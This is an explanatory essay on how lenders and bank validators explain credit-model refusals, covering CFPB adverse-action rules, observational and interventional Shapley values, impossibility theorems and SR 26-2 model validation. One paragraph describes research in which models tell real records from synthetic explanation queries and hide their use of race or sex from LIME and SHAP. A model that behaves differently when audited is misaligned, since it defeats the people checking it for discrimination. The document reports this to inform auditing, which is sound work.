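In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to everyone who enforces consumer-finance law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau held that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. A lender that cannot find out why its model refuses people therefore cannot lawfully use that model to refuse them.

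The CFPB's sample forms list common reasons that lenders can tick, but its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) bars them from ticking the nearest one if the real reason is missing. If a lender uses a model and refuses an applicant because of her profession, citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes that her profession matters because of future earnings. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

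The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with 65 other documents (Federal Register, 2025; CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The bureau said it now issues guidance only when doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but meanwhile it does not intend to prioritise action against companies that depart from the guidance.

The duty to give reasons did not change. NCLC (2025), an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which advises consumers' lawyers, points out that the statute, the regulation and the official commentary remain in force, and that the bureau did not criticise the content of any single document. The withdrawal notice includes the 2023 circular, although the centre's list of withdrawn ECOA guidance omits it. Lenders must still give specific and principal reasons that describe the factors they actually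 used. They still may not simply tick the closest reason on a form, because that ban comes from the commentary to Regulation B, which the circular was quoting.

The CFPB no longer officially backs its worked examples about professions and shops or its explicit statement on opaque algorithms, though the circulars were never binding in themselves. It is also cutting enforcement back to what statutes require of it, which may matter more in practice. State officials and other federal agencies can enforce many of the same laws.

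### Choosing reasons on a points table

Even on a scorecard that anybody can read, the principal reasons for refusing a loan depend on a comparison with other applicants. The CFPB accepts two methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

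Take an invented scorecard with three factors and a pass mark of 80 points. The applicant scores 66.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 33 | 40 | −7 | 42 | −9 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | −2 | 34 | −14 |
| Years with employer | 13 | 18 | −5 | 16 | −3 |
| Total | 66 | 80 | −14 | 92 | −26 |

Her payment history ranks first among the reasons for refusal in the first comparison and her income ranks last, but income ranks first when she is compared with all applicants. Both rankings are correct, and the lender may lawfully use either.

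On a scorecard of this kind, the points for each factor add up, so a lender can calculate the gap for one factor without considering the others. In many machine-learning models, though, the effect of income depends on everything else in the application. These models have no points for income to look up, so the lender needs a rule for dividing one output among inputs that act together.

### The Shapley value

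Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, published such a rule in 1953 for a problem in game theory, the division of a joint profit among the members of a team. For each possible group of members S, write v(S) for what that group would earn by itself. With n members in the full team N, the share of member j is

φⱼ = Σ over S ⊆ N \ {j} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what j adds by joining the group S. The fraction is the probability that S is exactly the group already there when j arrives, if the team assembles in random order. So the Shapley value is a member's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

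Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total, v(N) − v(∅). Members who always contribute the same amount receive the same share, and a member who never adds anything receives zero. If two games are added together, each member's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games.

An analyst explains a prediction by treating the features as the team and the model's output as the profit. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since 30 features form 2³⁰ groups, more than a billion. Software therefore uses a sample of the groups.

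The difficulty is defining v(S), the output when only the features in S are "present". A credit model that expects 30 entries cannot run on three, so the analyst has to fill in the others, usually in one of two ways. Here f denotes the model, X a randomly chosen applicant, x the applicant whose refusal needs explaining, and x_S her values for the features in S.

The observational version takes the average output among people who share her values on S:

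v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional version keeps her values on S and fills in the rest from randomly chosen applicants, whether or not the combination makes sense:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], with X_rest drawn independently of x_S

When a model adds up separate scores for each factor, a factor's interventional Shapley value is the applicant's score for that factor minus the average score for it, which is the gap in the table above. When a lender chooses between the CFPB's two methods, it is choosing the population from which the missing values come.

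### One refusal, two answers

Suppose that a model takes two inputs, income x₁ and years with the current employer x₂, but its output is simply

f = x₁

The lender's model takes income and years of service as inputs but uses only income. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so each has an average of 0 and is measured in standard deviations. Their correlation is 0.8, because people with long service tend to earn more in this invented population. An applicant at (−2, −2) is two standard deviations below average on both, and the lender refuses her.

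For two features, the Shapley formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

and the same with 1 and 2 exchanged for φ₂. The two versions disagree about only one of the four values it needs.

| Known features | Observational v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | −2 | −2 |
| Years with employer | 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6 | 0 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

With these correlated normal variables, people whose length of service is −2 have an average income of −1.6. The observational version uses that average. The interventional version combines her length of service with incomes from the whole population, which average 0.

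The observational shares are therefore

φ₁ = ½ (−2 − 0) + ½ (−2 + 1.6) = −1.2

φ₂ = ½ (−1.6 − 0) + ½ (−2 + 2) = −0.8

and the interventional shares are

φ₁ = ½ (−2 − 0) + ½ (−2 − 0) = −2

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (−2 + 2) = 0

Both pairs add up to −2, as they should. But the observational version assigns 40 per cent of the shortfall to a feature the model never uses. If the lender put "years with employer" in the notice, it would give a reason that played no part in the refusal. A validator could show this by entering 20 years of service and seeing that the score does not change.

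The observational value of −0.8 measures something different, which is how much better someone can forecast the applicant's score after learning only how long she has been in her job. The arithmetic is correct, and a better sample would give the same result.

### Impossible applicants and hidden proxies

The interventional version has a different weakness, which is that it can use combinations of features that almost never occur in real people. To calculate v({2}) in the example, it pairs the applicant's very short service with incomes drawn from the whole population. About one in six of those incomes is more than one standard deviation above average, but fewer than one in 100,000 real people with service as short as hers earn that much.

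This is harmless when f = x₁, because the formula is equally sensible for every input. But the data used to train a flexible model comes from real applicants and includes no such people, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. The interventional value averages these outputs with the others, so an explanation of a real refusal can depend on the model's outputs for applicants who will never exist.

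A dishonest lender could exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that first estimated whether a record was real or synthetic. The models used a sensitive characteristic, such as race or sex, to judge real records, and a harmless feature to judge the synthetic ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless feature, although the models discriminated when judging real people. One of the datasets consisted of German loan applications.

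A proxy can also stay hidden without anyone intending it. Suppose x₂ is the applicant's age, which ECOA protects, and the model uses only x₁, a spending record whose correlation with age is 0.8. The interventional value for age is zero, because changing the age entry changes nothing. This describes the model correctly, but a supervisor would be wrong to take it as evidence of equal treatment, since the refusals follow age closely. The observational value of −0.8 would show the connection.

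### The dispute between the versions

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational average when they introduced it in 2017, but to calculate it they often treated features as independent, which amounts to using the interventional average. Other researchers regarded this shortcut as an error and developed better estimates of the observational value.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the shortcut was correct. They distinguish the applicant's real income from the number that someone enters into the model. The entries cause the output, and an analyst can change one without changing the rest. Correlations between features across applicants therefore have no bearing on which entries produced a given output. In causal notation, the relevant quantity is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" marks a value that somebody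 sets rather than observes. For the model's own entries, this equals the interventional average.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues defended the observational version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They objected that the interventional calculation uses unrealistic combinations of feature values, so it can give incorrect explanations, and that it can hide a model's dependence on sensitive characteristics. They proposed learning from the data which combinations are realistic and filling in the missing features accordingly.

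Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of version depends on the use. They compared the versions on two real problems. The interventional version did better for credit risk, where the purpose was to explain a particular model to borrowers, and the observational version did better for a biological problem, where researchers wanted to know which measurements are related to the outcome.

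A further proposal is to bring in knowledge about cause and effect in the world. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, let a change in one real characteristic spread to the others that it influences. In the income example, the result then depends on why income and length of service go together:

| Assumption about the world | Share of income | Share of years with employer |
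|---|---|---|
| Long service raises income | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| High income makes people stay | −2 | 0 |
| Something else, such as age, raises both | −2 | 0 |

All three assumptions fit a correlation of 0.8 equally well, just as rival accounts of asthma fitted the pneumonia records. The causal version has the advantage of making the assumption explicit, but a lender would need evidence from outside its loan files to defend it.

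Janzing and Frye disagree less than the tone of their papers suggests. Janzing and colleagues explain how a calculation reached its result, and for this purpose a feature the calculation doesn't use must get zero credit. Frye and colleagues care about what the model does to the people it is used on. Their strongest argument is that a value based on impossible applicants may be unreliable even as a description of how the calculation applies to real ones. A validator can partly check this by counting how many of the synthetic records resemble anyone in the lender's files.

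### Reasons for refusal and the search for discrimination

According to the CFPB, adverse-action notices help prevent and identify discrimination, and applicants learn from them why they were refused, so that they can improve their credit or correct mistakes. Neither version of the Shapley value serves all these purposes.

The interventional version is the better fit for the notice itself, because the CFPB's commentary allows only factors that the lender actually scored, and this version always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores. A lender that mechanically reports the largest values could still leave out an important reason. For example, a model might put a small weight on each of ten closely related shopping records, so that each contributes −0.2 to the score and together they contribute −2. If four other factors contribute −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.25, a notice with the top four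 reasons would list only those four and omit the shopping records, which account for 58 per cent of the total shortfall of −3.45.

The observational version would not help, because it would also spread the credit over the ten records. The lender can avoid the problem by adding up the values of related features before ranking them. But it then needs a specific name for the group, and the CFPB had judged "purchasing history" too vague.

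To look for discrimination, a supervisor needs to know whether outcomes vary with a protected characteristic, including one the model never receives. The observational version can reveal this, but it cannot determine whether the connection is improper. For example, age would receive credit even if the model used only income, provided income rose with age. Comparing refusal rates between groups, first overall and then among applicants with similar finances, is a more direct test and doesn't require dividing credit among features.

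The law on such patterns has recently changed. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B with effect from 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a neutral criterion could be unlawful because it disproportionately affected a protected group, unless the lender had a legitimate need for it that it could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. Now the regulation prohibits a neutral criterion only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. Attribution values cannot establish intention, but they may still lead an investigator to a feature whose history is worth examining. Cooley also notes that state laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on effects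 alone.

### Advice on what to change

For two reasons, none of the attributions discussed so far supports by itself the conclusion that a refused applicant should earn more. She will probably draw that conclusion if she reads that her income was a principal reason for the refusal.

Changing an entry in the model is different from changing a person's circumstances. Suppose a lender awards two points for every 10,000 dollars of income and one point for every year with the current employer, and requires 11 points. An applicant who earns 30,000 dollars and has been in her job for four years has 6 + 4 = 10 points. If an analyst changes the income entry to 40,000 dollars, her score rises to 8 + 4 = 12 and she passes. But she may have to change jobs to earn that much. If she does, her years with the employer go back to zero and her score falls to 8.

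The analyst's experiment was correct about the model, but it held the applicant's length of service fixed, which she cannot do. Useful advice has to include the side effects of each step, how long it takes and whether she can take it at all. Counterfactual explanations have the same limitation, as the previous section described. The same caution applies to the credit example of Chen and colleagues, which tested the attributions by changing the model's inputs and did not follow borrowers who changed their circumstances.

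An applicant who changes a feature to improve her score may not become more likely to repay. For example, a model might give better scores to people who have a landline telephone, and an applicant could install one without becoming any more reliable. The lender would have good reason not to advise applicants to do this, but the law might still require it to name the lack of a landline as a reason for the refusal.

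The other problem is with the attribution itself. A Shapley value compares the applicant with an average, so it does not necessarily show what would happen if her present circumstances changed slightly.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved theorems about this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). The theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sums of its attributions for the individual models. SHAP and integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

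A hypothetical example with a single input is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose applicants have savings of 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 dollars, each equally common, and two lenders use different models.

| Savings | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 0 | 9 |
| 2,000 dollars | 3 | 3 |
| 3,000 dollars | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

An applicant with 2,000 dollars in savings scores 3 under both models, one point below the average. Savings are the only feature, so completeness requires the whole difference to be attributed to them, and their attribution is −1 under both models. Saving another 1,000 dollars would raise her score by six points under model A but lower it by three under model B. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which would happen.

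The theorems extend this to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any moderately rich class of models, including ordinary neural networks, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. This covers questions such as whether the output would rise if a feature rose, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what an applicant should change to get a different result.

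The result concerns only what the attributions can guarantee, and they may still often be informative for the models that lenders build. It also does not apply to models restricted to simple forms. For example, if every extra dollar of income adds the same amount to the score, a negative attribution for income does mean that more income would help. But the lender has to establish by other means that its model has such a form, because the attribution cannot show it.

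Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that analysts first specify the question and then test it directly on the model. In the savings example, one run with 3,000 dollars is enough. For a notice, the lender could take each proposed reason, replace the applicant's value with a better one that is realistic for her, and record whether the score improves. This takes more runs when features interact, since two entries may affect the score only when changed together. Direct tests still require far less computation than a billion group values, and anybody with access to the model can repeat them.

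### How often methods disagree

A lender that uses several tools to explain the same refusal will often get different lists of reasons. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists and compared widely used methods, such as LIME and SHAP, on several datasets, including one of German credit records. They measured whether two methods chose the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same sign. The methods frequently disagreed, and practitioners often resolved the conflict with their own rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

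Some of these conflicts are like the one between −0.8 and 0, where the two numbers are answers to different questions. A lender can resolve such a conflict by stating which question the notice has to answer. Others arise because the explanations are unstable. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, studied this instability using UK mortgage records from 2016 to 2020. As they made defaults progressively rarer relative to repayments, LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable. This is a problem for lenders because default is rare in the portfolios where they use such models.

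*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study by the US research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, describes a test closer to the legal duty. The researchers tested whether commercial and open-source tools could identify the features behind a refusal in credit models of varying complexity. They checked each tool's answers by altering the features it had named and observing how far the model's prediction moved. Some tools found features that drove the predictions, even in complex models. But the quality varied, no tool was best for every purpose, and the results depended on how people used the tools.

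The FinRegLab study provides better evidence for a notice than agreement between tools. It also suggests records a regulator could ask a lender to keep for a sample of refusals: the reasons given, the comparison group, and the change in score from altering each reason. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but does not prescribe such a test.

### Explanations without access to the model

An outside investigator often cannot run the lender's model. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation. It uses a table of past cases with the model's outputs, and measures how much each feature helps to predict those outputs.

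The method fits one curve fⱼ for each feature, plus a constant G, so that the curves predict the model's output C(x) as well as possible from any subset J of the features:

C(x) ≈ F( Σ over j in J of fⱼ(xⱼ) + G )

F is a fixed function that turns the sum into a probability where the task requires one. During fitting, the computer repeatedly hides a random selection of features. It fits the curves once for the whole dataset, whereas by default SHAP runs the model about 500 additional times for each case, and LIME about 5,000. Rawal and colleagues calculate that for one language model they could produce 13 million further explanations in the time SHAP needs for one.

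Applied to the income example, the formula gives a third answer. If each feature has an even chance of being hidden, and the fit minimises the squared error, the curves are straight lines whose slopes a₁ and a₂ satisfy

a₁ = 1 − 0.4 a₂ and a₂ = 0.8 − 0.4 a₁

The solution is a₁ ≈ 0.81 and a₂ ≈ 0.48. For the applicant at (−2, −2), income therefore receives about −1.62 and years with the employer about −0.95. These do not add up to −2, because each curve also has to fit the cases where the other feature is hidden. The unused feature receives even more credit than under the observational Shapley value.

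In a medical example from the paper, a model gives a 30-year-old patient a 23.5 per cent probability of diabetes. Her age lowers the probability in the Rule of Thumb explanation but raises it in the SHAP explanation. The Rule of Thumb explanation describes how someone should revise a forecast of the model's output on learning her age, while the SHAP explanation describes how the output changes when someone alters the age entered.

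Rawal and colleagues also compared explanations of predicted court decisions with passages that people had marked as important. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62, while random marking scored 0.47. Agreement with human readers is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the model may have relied on passages that no lawyer would consider relevant. In another test, the researchers created one feature that predicted the model's behaviour and one that did not, and only their method classified both correctly. However, this test defined correctness by the same property that their method optimises, which is the problem with benchmarks that Schuster and Boge described.

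Rawal and colleagues' method has an advantage for outside audits because it works on the recorded decisions and can include characteristics that the model never received. A state regulator with a lender's files could use it to find out whether refusals vary with race or age. Auditors without access to the model commonly train an imitation of it and explain the imitation instead. Rawal and colleagues show that these explanations can change with the choice of imitation, so a company could dispute any of them.

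The paper presents the method as meeting specific requirements of leading AI regulations. But if a lender used it to write notices under Regulation B, the letter to the applicant in the example would wrongly give her years with the employer as a reason for the refusal. The lender could discover the mistake by changing that entry and rerunning the model, but an outside auditor with only the files could not.

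## Bank model validation: explanation as one kind of evidence

A lender's own validators, unlike many outside auditors, can run the model, change its inputs and retrain it. They have to assess whether the bank should use the model at all, which is a broader question than why it refused one applicant. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 US guidance for this work, SR 11-7. Under its successor, SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), explanation is one of several kinds of evidence that a validator may use, and a bank can do without it.

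### Effective challenge and the parts of validation

The guidance concerns model risk, the potential for financial harm from decisions that rely on a model's output. The model may be faulty, or somebody may use a good model for the wrong purpose. To control this risk, the agencies recommend "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise the model throughout its life and get it changed where necessary. These experts need the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to have the faults corrected, even if that delays a launch.

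Validation normally starts before a bank first uses a model, and it has three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, including the data, the assumptions and the developers' tests. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's output with what happened, for example, predicted defaults with actual ones. Ongoing monitoring after launch checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

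Explanation is part of assessing a model's conceptual soundness. For some models, such as a formula for the price of a bond, a validator can check the underlying theory. A learned model of loan defaults has no theory of why people default, only patterns from past loans. The agencies suggest that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. Because they present these as alternatives, a bank can compare its model with another one without explaining it. The agencies do not define an interpretability measure or describe how to test one, but they advise validators to assess the quality of the developers' evidence, which would include any explanation.

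The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

American supervisors used to ask more of banks on explainability. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed model-risk guidelines from five countries in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements. One of the guidelines was the OCC's 2021 handbook. If a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, the OCC expected the bank to decide whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. The OCC rescinded the handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the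 bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2.

### Generative and agentic systems

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because both are new and change quickly. It still covers other machine-learning models, including most credit models. In April the agencies also said they would issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they had apparently not published it by the end of November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate FDIC request for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology.

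Meanwhile, the OCC acted alone. Its 4 November bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". In *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. According to the OCC (2026), the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and SR 26-2's principles cover the rest.

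The framework creates no new requirements. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), it gives examiners a way to score each use of AI, and one factor is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse-action notice. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that, unlike in ordinary validation, a single validation before launch may not be enough for a system that can answer the same question differently each time or that changes whenever its supplier updates it.

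### One credit model's file

An invented example shows what explanation can contribute to the validation of an ordinary credit model. A bank wants to use gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, to approve personal loans. The model uses 60 inputs to predict whether an applicant will default within a year. The developers kept 10,000 past loans out of training, and 400 of those loans defaulted. On these loans the model has an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the bank's existing scorecard. It does equally well on loans from a later year.

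The validator runs a feature attribution tool on the test loans. The most influential input is the number of times the bank telephoned the customer in the past month. She asks what date this number comes from and learns that the developers used its value on the day they extracted the data, long after the loans began. It therefore includes calls from the debt-collection department to people who had already stopped paying. Statisticians call this leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome.

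| | Defaulted | Repaid | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank had telephoned | 300 | 480 | 38.5% |
| Bank had not telephoned | 100 | 9,120 | 1.1% |
| All test loans | 400 | 9,600 | 4.0% |

New applicants do not yet have the loan, so nobody has chased them for payments on it. In live use, the model would therefore treat almost everyone like the middle row and forecast about 108 defaults per 10,000 loans, when 400 is more realistic. The outcome tests did not reveal the problem because every test loan came from the same faulty extract. Monitoring would have revealed it only after the bank had lent the money.

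The validator then has to test the suspicion that the attribution raised. She sets the number of calls to zero in every record and reruns the model, and the average forecast drops from 4 per cent to about 1 per cent. When the developers retrain the model without that input, its AUC falls to 0.79. They may not welcome this if they have already promised management 0.91, which is why effective challenge requires independence and standing as well as expertise. The validator could have found the fault without any explanation by checking the date of all 60 inputs, but with the attribution she knew which one to check first.

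She then varies one input at a time for individual applicants and plots the forecasts. Predicted risk rises with the share of the credit-card limit that an applicant has used, but starts to fall above 90 per cent, which seems wrong. Only 150 of the test loans went to people above that level, and three of those (2 per cent) defaulted. The bank's loan officers had usually refused such applicants unless they had a guarantor, which the model's inputs do not record. As with the asthmatic pneumonia patients, a past decision made a dangerous condition look safe. Once the bank relies on the model alone, applicants without a guarantor will receive the same low forecast.

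Outcomes analysis cannot correct this either, because the bank does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid. The developers could retrain the model with a constraint that predicted risk never falls as card use rises. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Alonso-Robisco and others to constrain credit models during training to improve both accuracy and interpretability.

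However, such a constraint relies on the validator's belief about which sign is right. The Dutch financial supervisors, whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite, warn that AI can produce counterintuitive results that are better estimates than those of traditional models. An odd curve is therefore a reason to look for more evidence, such as credit-bureau records of how the refused applicants repaid other lenders.

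The validator's last finding is that the model's forecast depends on the day of the week an applicant is paid. Changing it from Thursday to Friday raises one applicant's forecast from 3 to 5 per cent. A large hospital group in the region pays on Thursdays, so the model has been using payday as a proxy for a secure job. This works well on past data, but if the hospital group changes its payday, thousands of customers will look riskier although their finances are the same. The bank would also have to tell some refused applicants that their payday was a principal reason.

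The developers want to keep the input because it makes the model slightly more accurate. If the validator agrees, she can make its monitoring a condition. Banks often measure such changes with the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of applicants in group i when the bank developed the model and aᵢ is the share now. If the share paid on Thursdays falls from 20 to 5 per cent, the index is

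(0.05 − 0.20) · ln(0.05 / 0.20) + (0.95 − 0.80) · ln(0.95 / 0.80) ≈ 0.21 + 0.03 ≈ 0.23

A common rule of thumb is that a bank should investigate any index value above 0.1. The index gives a warning within weeks, whereas defaults take months to appear. It cannot show whether a change in an input matters to the forecasts. To judge that, the validator needs to know how the model uses the input.

### Faults that only outcomes reveal

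An explanation can look perfectly sensible while every forecast is too low. Suppose a second model gives each applicant the same score as the first plus a constant c, on the scale log(p / (1 − p)). The Shapley value of each input depends only on differences between outputs, and there the constant cancels out:

[v(S ∪ {j}) + c] − [v(S) + c] = v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)

The two models therefore have identical attributions. They also rank applicants in the same order, so they have the same AUC. But with c = ln 2, the second model forecasts a default risk of 7.7 per cent where the first forecasts 4 per cent. To find out which is right, the bank must compare the forecasts with actual defaults.

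For example, a bank might take 2,000 loans with a forecast default rate of 3 per cent and expect 60 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6. If 85 borrowers default, that is more than three standard deviations above the expected number, and the bank should recalibrate the model. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, but defaults are correlated in a recession, so a bad year can produce the same excess even if the model's long-run average is right.

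Explanations also cannot show that a model has no other faults. An input that ranks fortieth in importance across all applicants may decide the outcome for fifty of them, and the validator will probably not look at it. She also cannot use an explanation to determine how a model trained in prosperous years will perform in a recession. She can see how the model uses income and debt, but not whether people with the same income and debt will behave differently when jobs become scarce.

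### The case for readable models only

A bank could avoid much of this investigation by using a model that its validator can read. Suppose the developers also fit an additive model like the one for pneumonia. Its AUC is 0.785, compared with 0.790 for the corrected boosted trees. If the bank approved the best 9,000 of the 10,000 test applicants, 250 would default under the boosted trees and 255 under the additive model. If the bank loses 5,000 dollars on each default, the opaque boosted trees would save it 25,000 dollars.

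Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere; if it did, it could replace the original. If the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, a loan officer cannot tell whether to believe it in the case she is deciding. Rudin proposes that for some of these decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she proposes requiring anyone who offers a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models.

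Rudin expects that simple models as accurate as black boxes usually exist when the inputs are meaningful, as they are in a loan application. If many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box from credit data and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes.

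The wider evidence on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, mostly supports her view. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets, running 68,500 models in all, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Supervisors disagree about the trade-off. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the European Banking Authority sees one, while Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute doubted in a 2023 report that complex models always predict better. An additive model may still miss interactions in a particular bank's data, but the bank can check by fitting both kinds of model to that data, which takes little work compared with validating an opaque model.

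Critics of Rudin can reply that a readable model may contain the same mistakes. A scorecard trained on the faulty extract would also have relied on the telephone calls, though a large weight on them would have been hard to miss. Readability also has limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes at once. A validator can work through 60 curves in a day or two, but a customer or board member will not. Where the complex model is much better, a bank that insists on the simple one refuses more people who would have repaid and lends to more people who cannot repay.

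### Opaque models under conditions

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use opaque models under certain conditions. Their paper does not represent the official position of the Bank for International Settlements. Supervisors could start by asking developers to justify a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by showing how much better it performs in various scenarios. They could also waive part of the explainability standard for a model whose performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The waiver should cover only a limited gap in explainability and depend on how risky the use is. In return, the bank might have to test the model's stability frequently, strengthen human oversight and install circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme situations.

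The boosted trees in the example would not qualify for such a waiver, since an advantage of 0.005 is too small to matter in practice. The proposal is also more demanding than SR 26-2, under which a bank could keep the trees after a benchmarking exercise without explaining them. But it would ease a problem the paper calls somewhat ironic, which is that supervisors ask most insistently for explanations of the models that banks find hardest to explain. This happens because guidelines usually require the most rigorous work on the riskiest models, and opacity raises a model's risk rating.

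The best argument for this approach is that explanations can be useful without being completely faithful. In the example, the validator used attributions and plots to decide what to investigate, then settled the matter by rerunning the model and asking about the data. An attribution that pointed to a harmless input would have wasted an hour of the validator's time. The danger is that a fault may not show up in any explanation. The paper therefore recommends using several methods for complex models, though it acknowledges that these methods are unstable and that there is no ground truth to check them against. A validator who relies on them needs to test the explanation method as well as the model.

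Validation is harder for banks that buy their models. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms reported that they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. SR 26-2 recommends validating a purchased model even if the supplier withholds its code and data. A bank without the code can at least enter altered applications and see how the output changes.

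### Limiting the damage in capital models

Some banks use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the funds they must hard against unexpected losses. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to do this. A model that underestimates risk leaves the bank with too little capital, but the bank benefits financially from a low estimate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that banning opaque models would remove the incentive to develop better ones. They suggest limiting such models to certain kinds of risk and exposure, or subjecting them to a stricter output floor.

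An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the result of the regulator's standard method. The international Basel III rules set the floor at 72.5 per cent of the standard result, once fully phased in. Consider a bank whose only business is 1,000 million dollars of consumer loans. The standard method gives these loans a risk weight of 75 per cent, and the bank's model gives them 40 per cent. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, the bank must hold the following amounts:

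| Method | Risk-weighted assets (million dollars) | Capital (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 750 | 60.0 |
| Bank's model without a floor | 400 | 32.0 |
| Bank's model with the 72.5% floor | 543.75 | 43.5 |
| Bank's model with a hypothetical 90% floor | 675 | 54.0 |

With the stricter floor, the opaque model can save the bank at most 6 million dollars in capital, so the supervisor can limit the damage from a serious error without understanding the model. However, the floor does not help applicants whom the model wrongly refuses. It also leaves the bank with little to gain from a better model, which weakens the incentive that the paper was meant to preserve.

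### Supervisors outside the United States

Several other supervisors pay more attention than the American agencies to who must understand a model. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, proposed in 2023 that validators should make sure the relevant stakeholders can understand a model. The finalised guideline takes effect in May 2027. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority counts poor explainability towards a model's complexity rating and expects banks to tell the people who use a model about its limitations. Under Singapore's principles for AI in finance, customers should be able to ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed.

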